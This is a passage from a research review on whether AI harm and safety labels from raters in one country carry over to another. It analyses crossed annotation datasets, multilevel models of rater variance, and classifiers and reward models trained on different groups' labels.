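| Chatbot offends the user | 55% | 96% |
| All | 46% | 88% |

The original and new labels differed on 492 exchanges, and in 475 of these only the new label was "unsafe". The method exaggerates this apparent shift in threshold, because three "unsafe" votes out of six were enough for an "unsafe" label. If all six raters had tossed coins, 66% of exchanges would have received that label. The rule doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because on 72.6% of exchanges most of the Nigerian raters and most of the Indian raters chose "unsafe".

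Classifiers produced the original labels in the first two rows, and people checked only a sample of 200, so those rows mostly compare people with software. The row on biased opinions is better evidence of a difference between populations, and it shows the largest increase.

Three volunteers are also too few to represent a country. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict, was 0.42 among the Indians and 0.19 among the Nigerians. Across all six raters it was 0.32, so a Nigerian volunteer seems to have agreed with the Indians at least as well as with the other Nigerians.

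### Why raters disagree

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause, because an explanation can help raters who don't recognise an insult but not those who understand it and find it acceptable. Lee and colleagues looked for causes in 400 of the 692 CREHate posts on which countries disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific cause, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. But two of the researchers inferred these causes from the posts, and their initial codes matched only moderately (kappa 0.56).

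Raters' own explanations are more direct evidence. The explanations in DIASAFETY-CC come from raters in two countries. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected 5,372 comments from 637 people who had judged 1,000 AI-generated images. They compared raters by ethnicity and gender, not by country, so the comments illustrate how people reach different labels but don't show which differences are national.

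#### Missing local knowledge

One post in CREHate is a joke about trees in Harlem, a historically Black part of New York, that likens Black people to monkeys. Every country's panel except South Africa's called it hateful. Another post uses an Australian slur for Aboriginal people, and the American and Singaporean panels did not call it hateful. But raters can sometimes recognize an insult that contains an unfamiliar word. A British post contains "pikey", a slur for Travellers, and every panel except Australia's called it hateful. Raters in other countries may have inferred the contempt from the rest of the sentence, which mocks the target for calling someone else uneducated.

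Countries agreed on 80.5% of the mostly American posts and 76.2% of the posts from the other four countries. Raters' lack of local knowledge could explain the difference, but so could the way Lee and colleagues selected the local posts. A third of those were comments that two raters from the home country had already disagreed about.

In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) set out to collect cases that depend on local knowledge. Their benchmark has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, each combining a short text with a picture. In one, a user asks whether to give someone a clock. The gift is physically harmless but taboo in Chinese culture, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. In another, a traveller is packing an e-cigarette, which is illegal to bring into Singapore.

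An outsider could easily call either plan fine, but Pluralis can't show how often that would happen, because raters in each place judged only that place's prompts and less than 1% of prompts appear in more than one place. A crossed study could have outsiders label prompts about plans like these twice, before and after reading an explanation. If their second labels matched the local ones, the earlier disagreement would have come from missing knowledge.

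Raters' comments in Wang and colleagues' study show how much a little context can affect the way people interpret an image. One image was made from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man. One rater wrote that the image "shows a man covered in blood", and another noted that people would think the same "without the explanations".

#### Sarcasm

Whether a sarcastic remark is hateful depends on what the reader thinks the writer meant. Labels differed between countries for one CREHate post that reads, "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" The writer could be mocking gay people or the idea that they carry cards.

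In an exchange from DIASAFETY-CC, a user claims there are no Black people in jail because the police execute them all. The chatbot replies, "That is a genius argument." The original label was "safe", which makes sense if the reply is sarcastic. All six new raters called it unsafe, and several explained that the chatbot was agreeing with a racist opinion.

However, raters who recognise sarcasm don't always label it safe. In another exchange, a user asks which humans don't deserve the right to life, and the chatbot answers, "Pregnant women according to anti abortion advocates." Ajayi and colleagues say the humour was lost on their raters because of the subject. But one of the Nigerian raters called the reply sarcastic and still thought it unsafe, objecting that it could upset people.

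#### Politics and religion

In D3CODE, raters disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexuality. Ratings of these comments had an average standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for comments chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

Davani and colleagues give three examples of comments that split the eight regions four to four. One comment blames feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. A majority of raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region or the Sinosphere. Another comment called a politician a "child predator Christian", and North America and the Arab countries were among the four regions where the majority did not find it offensive. Neither split separates Western regions from the rest.

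Examples like these are weak evidence about particular regions. A regional majority could rest on as few as three people. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided everywhere, eight regional votes would still split four to four 27% of the time. Davani and colleagues also picked the most divided comments out of thousands. A developer who wants to know whether Latin Americans find such a comment offensive needs many more labels for it.

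#### Different standards of harm

Some raters understand an item the same way but apply different standards. The volunteers in DIASAFETY-CC often labelled a chatbot unsafe for not objecting to something the user had said, even if its own words were polite. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people in some cultures think better of someone who confronts bad behaviour than of someone who tactfully ignores it. If so, populations differ in whether they count a failure to object as harm, which is a construct difference.

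The volunteers were also strict about medical advice. When a user asked whether steroids were necessary for a type of pneumonia, the chatbot said it wasn't sure but warned that blood pressure would "skyrocket" without them. Raters objected to such answers, even when the chatbot admitted uncertainty, because it could be wrong. Their strictness may reflect the instructions as much as their values, since the guidelines defined statements reserved for professionals as unsafe.

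Raters can also differ in what question they answer. Wang and colleagues told raters to judge the image, but some judged the prompt as well. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others counted a technical flaw as a harm because they saw distorted faces as signs of pain or violence.

The gap between groups also depends on whose harm raters are asked to judge. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70 when rating harm to themselves. The averages for harm to others were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. A study that asks only about harm to others could therefore miss part of the difference in how two populations react.

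Parrish and colleagues avoid one such confusion by asking raters separately whether a response is safe and whether it is culturally appropriate. Raters can then mark advice to give the clock as safe but inappropriate. With a single "harmful" label, raters who agree about the clock could still disagree about whether the label covers bad manners.

### Items that countries agree about

Labels for clearly harmless or clearly harmful items should carry over best. In Li and colleagues' American study, raters disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. They rated prompts with direct and tangible dangers, such as harm to children, as more harmful. The examples at the two ends of the scale were a question about the weather and a request for help with child trafficking, and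 few people are likely to disagree about either.

CREHate suggests that, on local topics, "not hateful" labels carry over between countries more reliably than "hateful" labels. When one country labelled a post not hateful, another agreed about 81% of the time, both for the American set and for the local posts from elsewhere. Agreement on posts labelled hateful was 80% for the American set but only 68% for the local posts. Part of that drop occurs because fewer of the local posts were hateful, and rarer labels are harder to match.

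Raters from different countries sometimes agree on how to label strong political criticism. One post called the EFF, a South African party, a terrorist organisation, and raters in all five countries labelled it "not hateful". They had read a definition of hate speech beforehand, which may have helped them to separate an attack on a party from an attack on an ethnic or religious group. Davani and colleagues gave a definition of extremely offensive language to half of their participants and let the rest use their own, so their data could be used to test whether a definition increases agreement between regions.

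Raters in D3CODE disagreed least about comments that a classifier had tagged as moral in tone (a standard deviation of 0.31). In DIASAFETY-CC, the original and new labels differed less for remarks about an individual than for remarks about a group. A developer with a small budget for new labels could therefore start with outputs about religion, ethnicity, gender and sexuality.

Some of the agreement on harmless items comes from how researchers select raters. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's task and removed anyone who failed even one. This excludes careless people, but also anyone with an unusually low threshold for offence.

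### Who took part, and what they labelled

Country and recruitment platform are hard to separate in CREHate. Lee and colleagues recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through a service called Tictag. Singapore's labels were the most unusual, and no other country's raters came through Tictag. The raters' ages also differed, with 73% of the South Africans in their twenties, against 3% of the Americans. Lee and colleagues found that labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education, so some of the gaps between countries may come from who signed up.

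Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read English well. Davani and colleagues accepted only participants who reported a high level of English. Someone in Brazil or China who meets that requirement and takes online surveys has probably seen more American media than most of their compatriots, which would make countries look more alike than they are. Multi3Hate, which Parrish and colleagues mention, went beyond English by using the same memes in five languages. Its raters came from five countries, and their judgements of hate also differed substantially.

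Weaker English could have the opposite effect and create differences unrelated to values. In D3CODE, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. It seems unlikely that people in China understood English internet comments better than Americans did. Some may have guessed rather than say they didn't understand, and Davani and colleagues could remove only the cases in which people admitted it. Guessing would also help explain why raters in the Sinosphere agreed with each other less than those in any other region.

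These crossed studies all collected absolute labels, so they can't show whether preference labels carry over better, as theory predicts when populations differ in their thresholds. PRISM includes comparisons between responses but is not crossed. A test would need raters in several countries to both choose between the same pairs of responses and label each response separately.

Finally, country is a rough proxy for culture. The Singaporean raters in Pluralis spoke Malay or Tamil, and none came from the Chinese majority. In CREHate, the Australian and British panels labelled as hateful a post complaining that Malays act "holier than thou", but the Singaporean panel did not. CREHate lists all of its Singaporean raters as Asian, without distinguishing Malay, Chinese and Indian Singaporeans. If few of the five Singaporeans who judged the post were Malay, the "Singaporean" label may mostly reflect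 the views of people the post does not insult.

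## How much of the disagreement comes from country, from the individual and from noise

A panel of Singaporeans and a panel of South Africans can label a post differently because the countries differ, because one panel happens to contain stricter people, or because raters answer partly at random. Recruiting in more countries helps only if the countries differ. Saakyan and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the eight datasets that report raters' demographics and geographic background. Cultural zone made a detectable difference in most of them, but it explained only a small part of the variation between raters.

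### Splitting a rating into parts

The researchers used multilevel models, which treat each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

A rater's strictness shifts all of that person's ratings by the same amount, and an item's severity does the same to every rating of that item. The remainder covers everything else, including careless answers and a person's particular reaction to one item. For yes-or-no labels, the sum is the log-odds of an "unsafe" verdict instead of the rating itself.

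The models estimate each part's variance, a measure of how widely it is spread. The table below converts the published estimates for three datasets into shares of the total variance. The last column is the portion of the raters' share that disappears when the model includes cultural zone.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Remainder | Explained by zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 22% | 22% | 56% | 1.1% |
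| CREHate | 53% | 7% | 41% | Under 0.1% |
| CulturalFrames | 11% | 40% | 49% | 7.4% |

In D3, which has the most ratings, the variance between individual raters is about 20 times the variance explained by zone. CulturalFrames shows the largest zone effect but provides the weakest evidence for one, because each culture's raters rated a different set of images. If the images for one culture were more stereotypical, its raters would look stricter.

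### What cultural zone adds

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether zone matters by fitting each model with and without it and comparing how well each version matched the ratings. A low p-value means that adding zone would be unlikely to improve the match this much if zone made no difference. They ran the test twice, first with zone as the only information about raters' backgrounds and then with zone added to age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

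| Dataset | p-value, zone alone | p-value, zone added to demographics | Rater variance removed by zone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 0.003 | 0.581 | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 18.4% |
| PRISM | 0.003 | 0.012 | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | 0.344 | 0.271 | 1.7% |
| D3 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 5.2% |
| CREHate | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
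| Severity | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | 3.3% |

Zone improved the predictions in six datasets on each test, but in only five on both. In DIVE, zone did not improve the predictions once the model included demographics. All of DIVE's raters live in the UK or the US, where ethnicity often goes with country of birth, so the two variables may carry much the same information. D3 and CulturalFrames did not record ethnicity, so their strong results show only that zone has an effect beyond age and gender.

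On average, zone removed 5.1% of the variance between raters when used alone and 4.6% when added to demographics. CulturalFrames raises both averages, and the median for zone alone is 2.9%.

#### Why zone fails in CREHate

The CREHate result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that panels from different countries disagree more often than chance would explain. This apparent conflict arises partly because the cultural map groups CREHate's five countries into only two zones. Singapore and South Africa share a zone, although their panels agreed less often than any other pair.

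Combining Singapore and South Africa hides a difference in strictness, because the average over both comes out close to zero. When Saakyan and colleagues used a grouping that separates them, the odds of a "hateful" label were about 32% higher among Singaporeans than in the three English-speaking countries, and about 6% lower among South Africans. The South African difference could easily be chance, but the grouping as a whole was significant (p = 0.002).

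Adding ethnicity also made zone significant, perhaps because it separated the two countries indirectly. All the Singaporean raters were Asian, and many of the Black raters were presumably South African. Ethnicity and country are so closely correlated that the model has little information for separating their effects.

Results elsewhere also depend on how researchers define culture. In PRISM, zone had a significant effect, but the two value scores on which the map is based did not (jointly, p = 0.903). In DIVE, zone predicted ratings when researchers assigned it by country of birth but not by nationality (p = 0.344). A developer who records only raters' nationality could therefore miss differences related to where they were born.

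#### How large the differences are

D3 shows the size of the regional differences most clearly. Compared with raters in English-speaking countries, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored the same comments 0.30 points higher on average, and raters in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 points lower. The 0.49-point gap between those two zones is the widest in the dataset. Individual strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.64 within a zone, so a randomly chosen rater from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than one from the Confucian zone about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two raters from the same zone.

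Zone therefore predicts any one person's ratings poorly, but it predicts the average of a large panel better because individual differences cancel out. For a single D3 comment, the random part of the gap between two panels of five has a standard deviation of about 0.78 points, enough to hide a real difference of 0.49. With panels of 50, the standard deviation falls to 0.25.

### Strictness is not ranking

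In these models, zone can only shift every item's rating by the same amount, so the models test for a threshold shift but do not measure re-ordering. Suppose raters in one zone score two comments 1 and 3, and raters in another zone score them 3 and 1. Both zones average 2, so the models would find no effect of zone, even though the zones disagree about which comment is worse.

This helps to explain the conflicting results on CREHate. Lee and colleagues counted every post on which two panels disagreed, whatever the reason. The multilevel test would miss most disagreements in which one country was stricter about some posts and more lenient about others.

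Researchers could measure re-ordering by adding a term for each combination of zone and item:

rating = average + zone's strictness + rater's strictness + item's severity + zone's reaction to this item + remainder

If the new term had a large variance, the zones would disagree about particular items, not just about the threshold for applying a label. Estimating that variance requires several raters from each zone per item, which the four crossed datasets have. At present, any differences in how the zones rank items in those datasets are mostly counted in the remainder, along with noise.

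A uniform difference in strictness between zones doesn't change which of two responses raters judge more harmful, so it leaves harm-only preference labels intact. A finding that zone explains 5% of rater variance therefore doesn't show how often those labels would fail.

#### The same demographic group in different zones

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether age, gender or ethnicity affects ratings differently in different zones. After correction for multiple tests, only D3 showed such an effect. Women rated comments 0.26 points higher than men in English-speaking countries but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. People over 50 were 0.11 points more lenient than those under 30 in English-speaking countries but 0.33 points stricter in the African-Islamic zone.

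Reweighting assumes that people in the same demographic group judge alike everywhere, and that assumption fails here. A developer who gave more weight to American women to represent women in the Confucian zone would move the labels in the wrong direction. Similar effects may have gone undetected in the other datasets, which are smaller than D3 and did not balance age and gender within each zone.

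### Items that only one group of countries calls unsafe

An average shift in strictness doesn't show how many verdicts would change. To estimate that number, Saakyan and colleagues devised a cultural sensitivity score. It looks for items that people in one group of countries would probably call unsafe and everyone else would probably call safe. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide countries into four groups, or quadrants, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression.
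2. Convert each rating to "safe" or "unsafe". In most datasets with a rating scale, anything above the lowest point counts as unsafe.
3. Ignore a quadrant's ratings of an item if it has fewer than three, or if all its raters are of the same gender, age group or, in some datasets, ethnicity.
4. For each remaining quadrant, calculate H, the probability that more than half of its population would call the item unsafe. The calculation starts by treating every possible share as equally likely and then updates on the ratings.
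5. Multiply one quadrant's H by (1 − H) for each of the others. If the result, S, exceeds 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, the item counts as culturally sensitive.

One D3 comment complained about how slowly the Roman Catholic Church learns. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. H is 0.002 for the first quadrant and 0.984 for the second. With only these two quadrants, S is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98, so the item easily passes.

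The rule flagged 13.9% of items in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate and 10.9% in D3, but only 3.0% in Severity. Raising the cut-off for S from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the average across datasets from 10.5% to 3.4%.

#### How many flags would occur by chance

Two small groups can fall on opposite sides of 50% even when their populations agree exactly. With three raters in a group, H is 0.06 if none says "unsafe", 0.31 if one does, 0.69 if two do and 0.94 if all three do. For two such groups, the rule flags an item if the numbers of "unsafe" ratings are 3 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 0.

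If half of each population considers the item unsafe, the six raters can answer in 64 equally likely ways, and the rule flags 14 of them, or 22%. The table gives the rate for other shares, always equal in the two populations.

| Share of both populations calling the item unsafe | Flagged when S exceeds 0.5 | Flagged when S exceeds 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 30% or 70% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% or 80% | 11% | 1% |
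| 10% or 90% | 4% | 0.1% |

If the items in a dataset ranged evenly from those nobody considers unsafe to those everybody does, the rule would flag about 13% of them even if the groups did not differ. The rate would be about 14% with five raters per group and roughly 7% with 26. The paper's appendix shows how the results change with the cut-offs but gives no chance baseline, so the headline figure of 10% is not enough on its own to conclude that cultures differ.

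A stricter cut-off removes most of the flags that arise by chance, but also some real differences. Two groups of three raters cannot produce an S above 0.88, however much their populations disagree. Randomly shuffling each item's raters between quadrants and reapplying the rule would give a better baseline. Lee and colleagues did something similar with their mixed panels.

Some evidence suggests that the flags are not all due to chance. In DICES-990, which compares the US with India, 107 items were unsafe only to the quadrant that contains India and 23 only to the one that contains the US. If the flags were due to chance alone, two groups of similar size should have about the same number. CREHate has a similar imbalance between two panels of five, with 92 items unsafe only to Singapore's quadrant and 49 only to South Africa's.

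#### What an American panel would miss

Saakyan and colleagues call the 10% a false negative rate, meaning the rate at which a panel without the affected group would wrongly pass an item as safe. But they divide by all items, including those that everyone considers safe. A developer may care more about what share of the items a target population considers unsafe would get through.

In DICES-990, the Indian majority called 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe and the American majority called 127 unsafe, according to verdicts that the researchers compiled for a separate test of language models as raters. Even if all 127 were among the 223, American labels would miss 96 conversations, so they miss at least 43% of those that the Indian majority considered unsafe. These counts depend on only 119 people, and a different sample of raters could change them considerably, but they still show that a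 modest share of all items can be a large share of the unsafe ones.

### Individuals against groups

If individuals differ so much more than zones do, a developer might do better to model each rater than to recruit by country. Saakyan and colleagues cite work, including a 2025 paper by Orlikowski and others, that found raters' individual behaviour more predictive of labels than their demographics. A rater's scores on the last 50 comments show how strict she is, while the fact that she is a 30-year-old Brazilian gives only the average strictness of people like her. Inferring an individual's view from the group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

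Saakyan and colleagues reply that individual values are expensive to collect and that recruiting by them is difficult to scale. A developer entering the Brazilian market can easily recruit Brazilians but has no list of people sorted by strictness. The developer doesn't need one to predict the population's average judgement, because a random sample of Brazilians will contain strict and lenient people in roughly the right proportions. A model of individual Americans, however accurate, doesn't show how many Brazilians resemble each of them.

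#### Individual differences in preference labels

The evidence that individuals differ comes mostly from absolute labels. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual differences in preference labels and found almost none that helped prediction. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a study of about 15,000 people in five countries. Their reward model gives each response a score with two parts:

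score for user u = shared score + personal adjustment for u

Training fits both the shared score and the personal adjustments to people's choices. The researchers then removed the personal adjustments and checked how well the shared score alone predicted choices not used in training. For 200 Community Alignment participants, with a median of 225 comparisons each, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After five comparisons from a new user, the adjusted score was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the shared score, and it was no more accurate even after 50.

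The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. In artificial data where each user had different tastes, a user's own scores were about 40 points more accurate than another user's, but in the real datasets that advantage was roughly zero. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

These results can be consistent with the large differences between raters in D3, because a rater's strictness, like a zone's, cancels out in a comparison. If individuals differ mainly in strictness, models of individual raters should help with absolute labels but do little for preference labels.

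That explanation is still a conjecture. Neither dataset's annotators were asked specifically which response was more harmful, and the Community Alignment sample was limited to English. The method also relies on features from an existing reward model, so it could miss preferences that those features don't capture. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or encoded in another way.

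### Labels that raters make up on the spot

More than half of the variance in D3 remains after accounting for each rater's general strictness and each comment's general severity. Some of it may reflect stable opinions, as when someone is lenient about everything except jokes about religion. The rest is noise, meaning that the same person would answer differently on another day. Researchers can separate the two only by asking the same person the same question more than once.

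Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels do not record an existing preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onward, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and may give a different answer months later. In other cases people care about the subject but form a judgement from whatever the question brings to mind.

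PRISM happens to include cases where the same person rated the same exchange more than once. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to participants having no opinion and 14 to participants forming a judgement on the spot.

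These 44 cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases based on their own reading of each exchange. Of the 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in the wider set, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

#### The same request in different words

For harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues examined scores from the 100 American raters in Li and colleagues' study, who rated chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Scores within these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

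Some of this inconsistency may be a reasonable response to the wording. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so raters as a group saw a difference that the researchers did not. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software are better evidence of noise, because they averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be worse, for example because it described cruelty to a cat more graphically. Only 8% of ratings put the milder prompt more than 15 points higher, but 65% put the two within 15 points of each other. If raters had to choose between two such prompts, many of their preference labels could be close to guesses.

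#### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of raters gave prompts harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random error would tend to cancel out in a large panel, but an error that mostly lowers harm scores would not.

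Random removal alone could account for some of the changed verdicts. If a developer dropped half of 100 raters at random, the verdict on a prompt with a 55–45 split would change about 16% of the time, and the verdict on one with a 60–40 split about 2% of the time. Random removal would change 18.6% of verdicts only if nearly all the prompts were close to evenly split, so most of the change probably comes from the difference in harshness.

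The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. A rater who gives 100 to every request that sounds dangerous will appear perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. Part of the link between consistency and harshness could therefore come from the scale, and a filter for consistency might select raters who use the scale's upper end rather than those with firmer opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

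The researchers argue against another possible explanation, inattention, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

All these harm ratings came from the United States, and it is not clear whether raters elsewhere are more or less consistent. If they are, the difference in consistency could be mistaken for a cultural one. Suppose two countries have identical values, but 60% of raters in one pool and 40% in the other belong to the more consistent type. If that type scores harm 13 points higher on average, the first pool's average would be about 2.6 points higher. Weak English or unclear instructions could produce such a gap, and a multilevel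 model would estimate it as a country effect.

Repeated items would help expose that problem but not a construct difference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

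## Models trained on one group's labels and tested on another's

Training a model on thousands of labels averages out some of the inconsistency between raters and may also blur differences between groups. A practical test of transfer is therefore to train one model on group A's labels and another on group B's, then compare how well they predict B's judgements. The model trained on B's labels is the benchmark, because a low score for A's model could mean only that it learned little.

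### Fairness labels from White and non-White Americans

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained models on one group's fairness labels and tested them on another's. They recruited 1,000 American raters online and showed them pairs of comments, often toxic, that were nearly identical except for the group they mentioned. For example, one comment might disparage Catholics and the other women. Raters could answer that it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other, that one deserved deletion more, or that a moderator could justifiably delete either one alone. The researchers counted the first answer as "unfair" and the other two as "not unfair". Each pair therefore received an absolute label for whether unequal treatment would be unfair, rather than a ranking of its two comments.

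The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, the 1,500 in an older set of 6,902 on which earlier raters had disagreed most. Classifiers trained on the new labels alone did not clearly beat guessing, so the researchers added the older labels. For most of the older pairs, raters had guessed what the average American would say, so the classifiers learned to predict those guesses rather than the raters' own opinions.

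The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "unfair" and "not unfair" pairs, so that guessing scores 50%.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on White raters' labels | Tested on non-White raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| White raters' labels | 66.5% | 58.4% |
| Non-White raters' labels | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| Everyone's labels | 64.5% | 57.4% |

On White raters' labels, the classifier trained on non-White raters' labels scores 8.4 points lower than the one trained on White raters' labels. On non-White raters' labels, the White-trained classifier scores 2.8 points higher than the non-White-trained one. These results suggest that White raters' labels carry over to non-White raters, but not the reverse. The evidence that White raters' labels carry over is weak, however, because the non-White-trained classifier was only 5.6 points better than guessing on non-White raters' labels.

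Most of the pattern could arise even if the two groups judged alike, provided that White raters' labels are better to learn from and easier to predict. On White labels, switching from White to non-White training data reduces balanced accuracy from 16.5 to 8.1 points above 50%, cutting that excess roughly in half. The same proportional cut on non-White labels would reduce the excess from 8.4 to 4.1 points, giving a balanced accuracy of 54.1%. The actual figure was 55.6%, and the difference of 1.5 points is about as large as the combined margin of error.

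Agis Lerner and colleagues say it is not entirely clear why one group's labels would be better to learn from, and suggest the amount of data and disagreement within groups as possible reasons. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The classifier trained on everyone's labels had the most data, yet it predicted non-White raters' labels no better than the classifier trained on White raters' labels did. Raters aged 38 or over outnumbered younger raters by about five to one, but the classifier trained on younger raters' labels was more accurate for both age groups. Disagreement within groups is a more plausible explanation for the difference by race, since "non-White" combines people of several ethnicities who may have little in common as raters.

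Before scoring a classifier on a group, the researchers used pairs they had set aside to adjust its cut-off to suit that group. This helped classifiers trained on another group's labels by removing most of the effect of a threshold shift. The 8.4-point gap must therefore come from a poorer classifier, a different ordering of the pairs, or both.

The raters' answers also give little reason to expect a large difference by race. In a regression that included age, politics and education, White raters had 0.91 times the odds of non-White raters of guessing that the average American would accept unequal treatment. If half of the non-White raters gave that answer, about 48% of otherwise similar White raters would. Education made a larger difference. Raters with only a high school education had 0.72 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree. The researchers had no record of education for the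 older labels, so they could not train separate classifiers by education level.

#### Guesses and opinions

Raters' guesses about the average American's view can differ systematically from their own views. Compared with younger raters, those aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment themselves, but 1.27 times the odds of attributing that view to the average American. Raters' own views matched their guesses 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ raters and 90% of the time among those over 67. Two groups that disagree about what is fair could therefore give the same labels because they have the same beliefs about public opinion.

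Agis Lerner and colleagues also combined the group classifiers by majority vote. Accuracy on non-White raters' majority labels was 60.5%, compared with 56.5% for the single classifier trained on everyone's labels. On White raters' labels, it was 68.4%, compared with 63.0%. Giving each group an equal vote may have helped, but combining several classifiers often improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. Combining the same number of classifiers, each trained on labels from a random sample of raters, would separate the two effects.

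### Hate speech classifiers from five countries

For harm, the closest equivalent uses CREHate, a set of 1,580 posts that panels in five English-speaking countries all labelled. Lee and colleagues used seven pretrained language models to train classifiers on each country's majority labels. On posts not used in training, classifiers from different countries made the same prediction 82.1% of the time on average. Agreement was 85.7% for the mostly American posts and 76.4% for the posts from the other four countries.

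These figures measure agreement between classifiers' predictions, so they don't show how well an Australian classifier predicts Singaporean labels. Two classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes. The classifiers scored about 70% against their own country's labels, on a measure that averages the results for hateful and non-hateful posts. If two classifiers were each right 70% of the time about identical labels and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only 58% of posts (0.7² + 0.3²). Their actual agreement was much higher, which suggests that they rely on similar cues, perhaps the presence of slurs, whichever country's labels they were trained on.

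The 82.1% also has no noise ceiling to compare it with, which here would be the agreement between two classifiers trained on labels from different raters in the same country.

Some posts do seem to need local labels. Only the South African panel found the comment "Wow. Rainbow turned completely black" hateful, which presumably alludes to the phrase "rainbow nation". Each of the five classifiers matched its own panel, so only the South African one flagged the comment.

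A second experiment gives better evidence that foreign labels are useful. Lee and colleagues trained a single model on all five countries' labels, with shared inner layers and a separate output for each country. It scored an average of 70.5 on Singaporean labels across the seven language models, compared with 66.3 for classifiers trained on Singaporean labels alone. Scores rose in every country, by between 1.9 points (Australia) and 4.9 points (the US). Adding foreign labels to a small local set therefore helped, but this doesn't show that they could replace the local set, because the model still trained on Singaporean labels. Training only on the other four countries' labels would have tested that.

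These labels also mix raters' own opinions with their guesses about what other people think. Raters were asked to judge each post from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would think about it. Classifiers trained on Singaporeans' labels may therefore have partly learned what Singaporeans believe other Singaporeans find hateful.

### Reward models tuned on one country's preferences

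Both experiments so far used absolute labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used preference labels from PRISM, where people score chatbots' replies in their own conversations. The researchers treated the higher-scoring of two replies as the preferred one. They took a general reward model, trained on broad preference data, and tuned a separate copy on each country's comparisons. They tested each copy on comparisons from other people in the same country.

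| Country | General model | Tuned on that country | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | +9.3 |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | +6.0 |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | +5.5 |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | +3.2 |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | +2.9 |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | +0.3 |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | −2.3 |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | +3.6 |

Oh and colleagues did not test any copy on another country's comparisons, so tuning on a different country might have helped just as much. The results therefore don't establish that Mexicans and Chileans have preferences that the general model missed.

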